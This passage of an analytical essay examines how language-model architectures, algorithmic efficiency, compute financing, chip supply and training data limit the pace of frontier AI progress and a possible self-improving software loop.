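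| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% | 24 attention, 69 linear attention | 27 KB |

GPT-2 could process only about 1,000 tokens at once. Its cache for a million tokens would take up about 300 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs about 10 gigabytes for the same number of tokens, although it has a thousand times as many parameters.

DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models keep the transformer architecture, V3's method of predicting several tokens at once and, with minor adjustments, its feed-forward layers. DeepSeek changed the attention layers, the connections between layers and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and uses 10 percent as much cache.

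Moonshot kept the basic design of Kimi K2 for a year, through K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, before replacing it with K3 in July 2026. K3.1 Pro followed just over three months later. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro has a different kind of attention in 24 of its 93 layers, with the other 69 unchanged. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, without a new pre-training run.

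DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which came out less than five months after V4, is the best example of a design changing within months. It splits the stack of layers into two halves with different functions and adds a large lookup memory. But it still uses attention and feed-forward layers, so the obsolescence claim holds much better for particular versions of the transformer than for the transformer itself.

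### What changed and how quickly it spread

The change with the largest effect on size is the mixture-of-experts layer. It replaces one big feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one that processes every token. A model can therefore store much more without doing more arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from earlier studies, that these layers roughly halve the compute needed for training. Google researchers tried them in language models in 2017, but they became standard only around 2025. In Raschka's gallery, every 2026 model with more than 33 billion parameters has them.

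Developers have also reduced the memory that attention uses. An attention layer makes many comparisons in parallel, and in GPT-2 each had its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several sets of queries share one set of keys and values. Nanbeige 4.3, for example, has 56 sets of queries and 8 of keys and values, so its cache of keys and values is a seventh of the size it would be without sharing. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores the keys and values in compressed form. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 96 designs with grouped-query attention or a close relative and 36 with latent attention, out of 138. Only four, including GPT-2, mainly use the original form.

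Sparse attention goes further by skipping most of the text. A small extra component scores the earlier tokens, and the attention layer uses only those with the highest scores. K3.1 Pro selects at most 2,048 tokens, or 0.2 percent of a million-token text. DeepSeek released its version of sparse attention in late 2025, and Z.ai was using it in GLM-5 by February 2026. By late November, 14 of the gallery's designs used it, including models from Mistral and Moonshot.

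Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. In Moonshot's version, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the layer retrieves what the summary already holds under each new token's key, compares it with the token's value and writes in the difference. Older information gradually fades. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing an earlier type of linear attention with Moonshot's version lowered the error by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

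A linear layer's fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers usually include one attention layer for about every three linear layers. Alibaba tried this mix in an experimental model, Qwen3-Next, in September 2025 and made it the main design of its Qwen3.5 models five months later. The mix is now used in 23 of the 138 designs.

State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size memory, but they have spread much more slowly. Researchers published Mamba in December 2023, and only nine of the designs contain it or similar layers. Six of those are NVIDIA models, and a seventh copies an NVIDIA design.

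Useful changes have therefore taken anything from a few months to most of a decade to spread. The quick ones spread quickly because companies publish them. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes how Moonshot started from DeepSeek's report on V3 and released its own trillion-parameter model six months later. A company can get a better design from a competitor's published work without having a feedback loop of its own.

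### Better models from the same design

Models can improve greatly without a change of architecture. Raschka points out that DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model built on the existing V3 architecture. The reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero much better at mathematics changed the values of V3's parameters but not its architecture.

OpenAI may have got even more out of one base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model as GPT-4o, and further training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If that is right, GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index without a new architecture, or even a new round of pre-training. It would also mean that a new architecture isn't needed to explain why scores started rising faster in 2024.

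Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run. They attribute smaller gains to most of the individual design changes they examined.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much training methods had improved overall. They fitted a scaling law in which each year has the same effect as adding parameters and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

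Halving at that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the compute used for the largest models grew about a millionfold, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scale. They estimated that the transformer alone gave a gain of about 7 times (with an interval of 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of average progress. They found no strong evidence that progress had accelerated drastically, but a smaller acceleration could easily have gone undetected in their data.

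Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the 8-month figure reflects a steady stream of inventions. In ablation experiments, they trained small transformers with older components put back one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small size. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, evidently because several improvements fix some of the same problems and their gains overlap.

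That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team looked at whether the gains grow with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

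The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, though the very largest models used more. That gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

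A factor of 3,360 is nearly 12 doublings, and the first two changes account for more than 10 of them.

Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends on which design is the baseline. Suppose a company uses the same transformer design every year and only increases the compute. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when compared with the previous year's transformer. Some of what looks like a series of inventions may be the result of spending more on compute for a single invention, the 2017 transformer.

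The extrapolation is the weakest point, because the transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs fewer. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the curves must extend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure, which suggests how sensitive the result is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found too little data on existing models to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

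Ho nevertheless accepts much of the argument and agrees that most of the progress may have come from better data. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of ten times a year would imply a millionfold gain, which he finds hard to believe when the two designs are so similar. His best guess is still about ten times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, when he includes training done after the main run.

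Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and J. Han tried to separate the effects of data and design directly. For Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), they trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

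Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think that measuring new designs by the compute they save understates their value, because many of these designs made larger training runs possible. A fix that saves no compute in a small model can still be essential if training would break down at a trillion parameters without it.

Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, the training recipe and the data. One architectural change lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot estimates that this alone made training about 25 percent more efficient, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

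These studies also affect the estimates of r, the returns to research. Tadepalli notes that gains independent of scale come to only about 9 percent a year. If software had improved that slowly while research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, r would be about 0.1, and a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would fizzle out. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because it leaves out better data, reasoning training and any future invention as good as the transformer. But it shows how much the case for a software loop depends on gains that, in the past, came with more compute.

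### Is a replacement near?

The most capable models are missing from these comparisons because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their designs. One of these companies could already have replaced the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use", but he wrote that in 2025, more than a year ago. The small gap between open and closed models is indirect evidence that the transformer is still in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best public closed models, and a secret design as superior as the transformer was to the LSTM would probably have produced a larger gap. Distillation weakens this argument, since it helps the open models keep up.

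The best argument that the transformer will soon be replaced starts with the hybrids. In Kimi K3, three quarters of the layers that look back at earlier tokens no longer use ordinary attention, and a year earlier few large models had any such layers. Progress in architecture has come in jumps separated by long periods of refinement, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The last jump, the transformer, took only a year or two to displace the LSTM. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, expects 2026 to begin another age of research after five years of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). AI agents can also now run many of the experiments needed to search for new designs.

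Hybrid models did not steadily reduce their use of attention in 2026, however, which suggests that it is not being phased out. Alibaba's Qwen models had three linear layers for every attention layer in both February and August. InclusionAI's Ling models had a ratio of seven to one in both February and October. Z.ai switched most layers of a smaller model to linear attention in August, but its larger GLM-5.4, from November, has attention in every layer. Of the 138 designs in Raschka's count, only xLSTM 7B has no attention at all.

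The newest idea to spread widely, the looped transformer, also keeps the transformer architecture. It runs some of its layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. Nanbeige released one with 4 billion parameters in July 2026, and by late November GLM-5.4 used the same approach with about 750 billion.

A true replacement for the transformer would also be hard to recognise. Its advantage might appear only in large training runs, as much of the transformer's did, and it could do worse than a transformer in small tests. To find out, a company would have to risk an expensive run on an unproven design, using chips and software that engineers have spent years adapting to transformers. More compute and cheaper experiments would make that risk easier to take, but a hybrid offers some of the same savings with much less risk.

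## Money, chips and data: can the pace be kept up?

Whichever architecture a company uses, a better model usually takes a larger training run, more experiments or better data. Lately, a clearly better model has overtaken the best one about every three and a half months. To keep up that pace, companies need several times as much computing power every year, the money to pay for it, and new material to train models on.

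### From better models to revenue to chips

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. But Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with nearly $7 billion the quarter before, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slower percentage growth.

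Much of Anthropic's computing goes into developing its next models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion and says less than a third of that went to serving customers. Revenue in those six months was about $16 billion, so computing for research and development cost the equivalent of more than a quarter of revenue. This suggests a link from revenue to compute, at least at Anthropic.

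It is harder to show that better models bring in the revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slow quarter partly on the models, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If that's right, revenue responds to quality within months, as the loop requires. But Claude Fable 5 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for at least the first six weeks of that quarter, so leading a benchmark wasn't enough to prevent a slow quarter. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters, according to Nolan.

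Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute also fell. It was a little over two dollars in the second quarter, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which would lower the figure to about $1.70 if both sources count the same costs.

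Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blames computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing bought under long contracts. But the loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. The falling return on compute is more worrying for the loop than the loss is.

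Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of the total, $70 billion, or about one year of revenue, is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use, and a smaller share comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending just by sending fewer requests.

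Small errors in a forecast can be very expensive when a company has to order chips years ahead. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explains in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) that slightly different growth rates compound into very different outcomes after a year or two. For example, revenue that grows by 8 percent a month is 6.3 times as large after two years, while at 10 percent a month it is 9.8 times as large. A company that ordered chips for 10 percent growth and got 8 percent would have about one and a half times as many as it could pay for.

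### Money from investors

Customers still pay for only part of the industry's growth. In 2025, OpenAI's reported revenue was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors had to supply much of the difference.

Lenders have also made loans against revenue that did not yet exist. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to it. Most of the money pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

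Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. This suggests that they trusted Anthropic's growth but wanted much higher interest for the risk. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

Investors may not always be so willing. A fall in share prices would make the next round of funding more expensive, though it wouldn't cancel existing chip orders. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even with no revenue, that would pay for more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate, or about 14 months if spending kept quadrupling every year. Anthropic can therefore wait out a bad market for a while. The cloud companies that supply much of its computing are less able to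 do so. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at the five largest would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

### Can a model pay for itself in time?

A training run costs the same whether the model sells for four months or four years, so losing customers to a rival early makes that cost harder to recover. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to work out whether GPT-5 earned back its cost. They counted the four months between its release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

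OpenAI earned about $6 billion in that period and spent about $4 billion on running its models, which left $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and office costs used up nearly all of this. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Even ignoring salaries and the other costs, GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the same rate to earn that back. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

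The estimate has errors in both directions. The $6 billion overstates GPT-5's revenue because it includes sales of OpenAI's older models. But it also leaves out what GPT-5 earned after its successor was released. GPT-5 Nano was still in regular commercial use almost 15 months after its release. Some of the $5 billion also paid for knowledge that OpenAI could use in later models.

A model can also keep earning money after it loses its lead if customers are tied to a product rather than a model, as with Anthropic's Claude Code. PitchBook puts that tool's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of corporate AI coding at 54 percent. A company loses much more when customers switch to a rival's model than when they switch to its own next model.

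Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* explains how Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks of each model as a separate business. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion the next year, while the company spends $10 billion training its successor. The first model is profitable, but the company loses $8 billion that year. Dubach notes that this works only if each model returns about twice its training cost and customers will pay enough extra for a model that cost ten times as much to train. If models stopped getting larger, the company could stop increasing its spending and keep the profits.

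Rapid turnover therefore reduces the revenue that is supposed to drive it. If rivals kept taking each other's customers within weeks, no model would earn much to help pay for the next one, and the companies would depend even more on investors.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The global supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI figures published in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts average growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Supply is growing fast, but these figures show no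 acceleration.

Training compute has been able to grow faster than the supply of chips partly because training runs have got longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worth it. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may finish with a better model than one that started a very long run earlier. Frontier runs will probably reach nine months around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies used more chips to compensate.

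The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, its more recent rate, they would reach that share in a little over three years.

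After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. Capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that faster growth, progress would slow but not stop, because even flat spending adds new chips every year, and the chips keep improving.

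### Waiting for data centres and power

Turning money into computing power takes a long time. Anthropic announced its building plan in November 2025. The chips for it arrive in about 16 batches, and lenders expect to have paid out $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for them by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement. That is long enough for the leading model to clearly change about five times.

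Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that every tenfold increase in compute adds to the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Because the sums are so large, investors are also likely to build in smaller steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next.

Data centres take time to build partly because they need a large electricity connection, permits and specialised equipment. Building on a site that already has these is faster than starting with an empty field. Anthropic's partners are building at five such sites at once, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, instead of waiting for one developer to prepare everything. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

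Epoch AI estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

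### How long a chip keeps its value

Chips also become obsolete. Chris Brightman, who runs the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, while the big technology companies spread its cost over five or six years in their accounts. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports Brightman's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, which made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

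Brightman's reason is that electricity is scarce and new chips do far more computing per watt. An old chip may still work, but it uses power that could run a better one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and says the company's chips and servers stay useful for five to six years.

The difference greatly affects the cost of AI. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 a year if it lasts three. If Brightman is right, companies also have to spend much of their money replacing old chips before they can add computing power. He estimates that only about a third of current spending goes to expansion.

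The market in 2026 seemed to favor Jassy's view. The price of chip time was rising, which makes older chips worth keeping, and lenders agreed to five-year leases secured mainly by the chips. But prices rose because computing capacity was scarce, so they could fall if supply caught up or demand weakened. Still, no one estimates that chips become obsolete within months, and even on Brightman's figures, a chip outlasts about ten clear changes of the leading model.

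### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Their 90 percent interval ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and they expected models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

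A rough calculation gives a similar date. Under the Chinchilla law, a company that uses five times as much compute each year should train on about 2.2 times as much data each year. If it started with 30 trillion tokens in 2026, it would need about 300 trillion in 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around 2029, about when funding could no longer sustain the present pace without a transformative commercial success.

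Companies are already paying for other kinds of data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, they spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, compared with tens of billions on compute. By some guesses, they use around 20 percent of their compute to generate data. Much of the data they buy comes from experts or consists of practice environments for reinforcement learning, where a model can attempt a task many times and get a score.

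More text of the same kind wouldn't always help. A model may have been trained on thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an accountant builds one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a problem of coverage, distinct from having too little data or data of poor quality.

### Will data slow self-improvement?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, told Transformer that data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. AI research needs many skills, he argues, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them. People learn much of this through experience and never write it down. Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. In this scenario, collecting enough recordings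 would take months, the first attempt at training on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, sees the same shortage. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, he needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them. He thinks anyone who rushes the work will end up with "slop". His account is direct evidence about current methods, but he sells environments and so has some interest in their being hard to make.

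Forethought replies that better algorithms can reduce the need for data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from far fewer examples is possible. If AI researchers found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, they wouldn't need millions of recordings of every job. The algorithm would probably work outside the data centre as well. The same learning algorithm has produced expert players of both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

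Forethought accepts that the shortage would slow the loop down. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and a technique that AI has just invented will have none. Models also learn from skilled people's examples, so once they surpass those people, someone or something has to create better examples from scratch. But Forethought thinks both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. If three improvements would have taken 6, 5 and 4 months, they might take 9, 7.5 and 6 months instead, so each would still be faster than the one before.

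The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays the same. If each new technique is further from anything people have written about, the handicap could grow at every step. In the example, the steps would stop getting shorter if the handicap grew by about a quarter each time. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to research was only 1.07, barely above the level at which a software loop accelerates, so even a slowly growing handicap could stop the loop from accelerating.

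The two sides disagree less about the present. Forethought's reply concerns a time when AI already does all the research, and Forethought considers data bottlenecks plausible before then. It also grants that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend overestimate what algorithms can do alone.

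### What would happen if growth halved

The table estimates the time between clear changes of the leading model, now about 3.5 months, if one input took twice as long to double as it does now. Training compute currently grows about fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so compute supplies roughly 60 percent of the combined growth, measured in doublings. The estimates use these figures and assume that capability follows the combined growth and that the number of competing companies stays the same. Where the table gives a range, the higher figure applies if software progress slows as much as compute because researchers can run fewer experiments.

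| Input | If growth halved | Months between clear leaders | When it would begin to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for compute | from 4 to 2 times a year | 4.7 to 6 | second half of 2028 |
| Training compute | from 5 to 2.2 times a year | 5 to 7 | next large training runs |
| Human text | from 2.2 to 1.5 times a year | under 4 | after several years |
| Expert data and environments | growth rate unknown | up to 7 in affected fields | within one or two releases |

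Money has a smaller effect than training compute because a dollar spent on chips buys about 30 percent more computing each year. The effect also takes longer to appear. Anthropic's revenue growth more than halved between the second and third quarters, yet its spending on compute rose by about 75 percent. Chips ordered before a slowdown would keep arriving for well over a year.

When growth in training compute would slow depends on where the shortage starts. If one company's supply slowed, its next large training run would be smaller than planned. If global chip production slowed, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their compute for a little over a year by taking a larger share of the chips.

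A shortage of text would slow progress only slightly because a company can train a larger model on the same text. Under the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues, three years of normal growth would remove 58 percent of the avoidable error, and three years with data growth halved would remove 54 percent. However, the model trained on less data would be more than three times as large, which would make it much more expensive to run. Expert data is harder to replace. If progress in a field depended entirely on new practice environments, it could slow by as much as the supply of those environments did.

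The last five clear leads lasted between 96 and 120 days, so two or three leads of 150 days or more would be a fairly good sign of a slowdown. Collecting that evidence would take about a year. A shortage of money could also lengthen leads by forcing companies to stop competing, even if the best model kept improving as fast as before.
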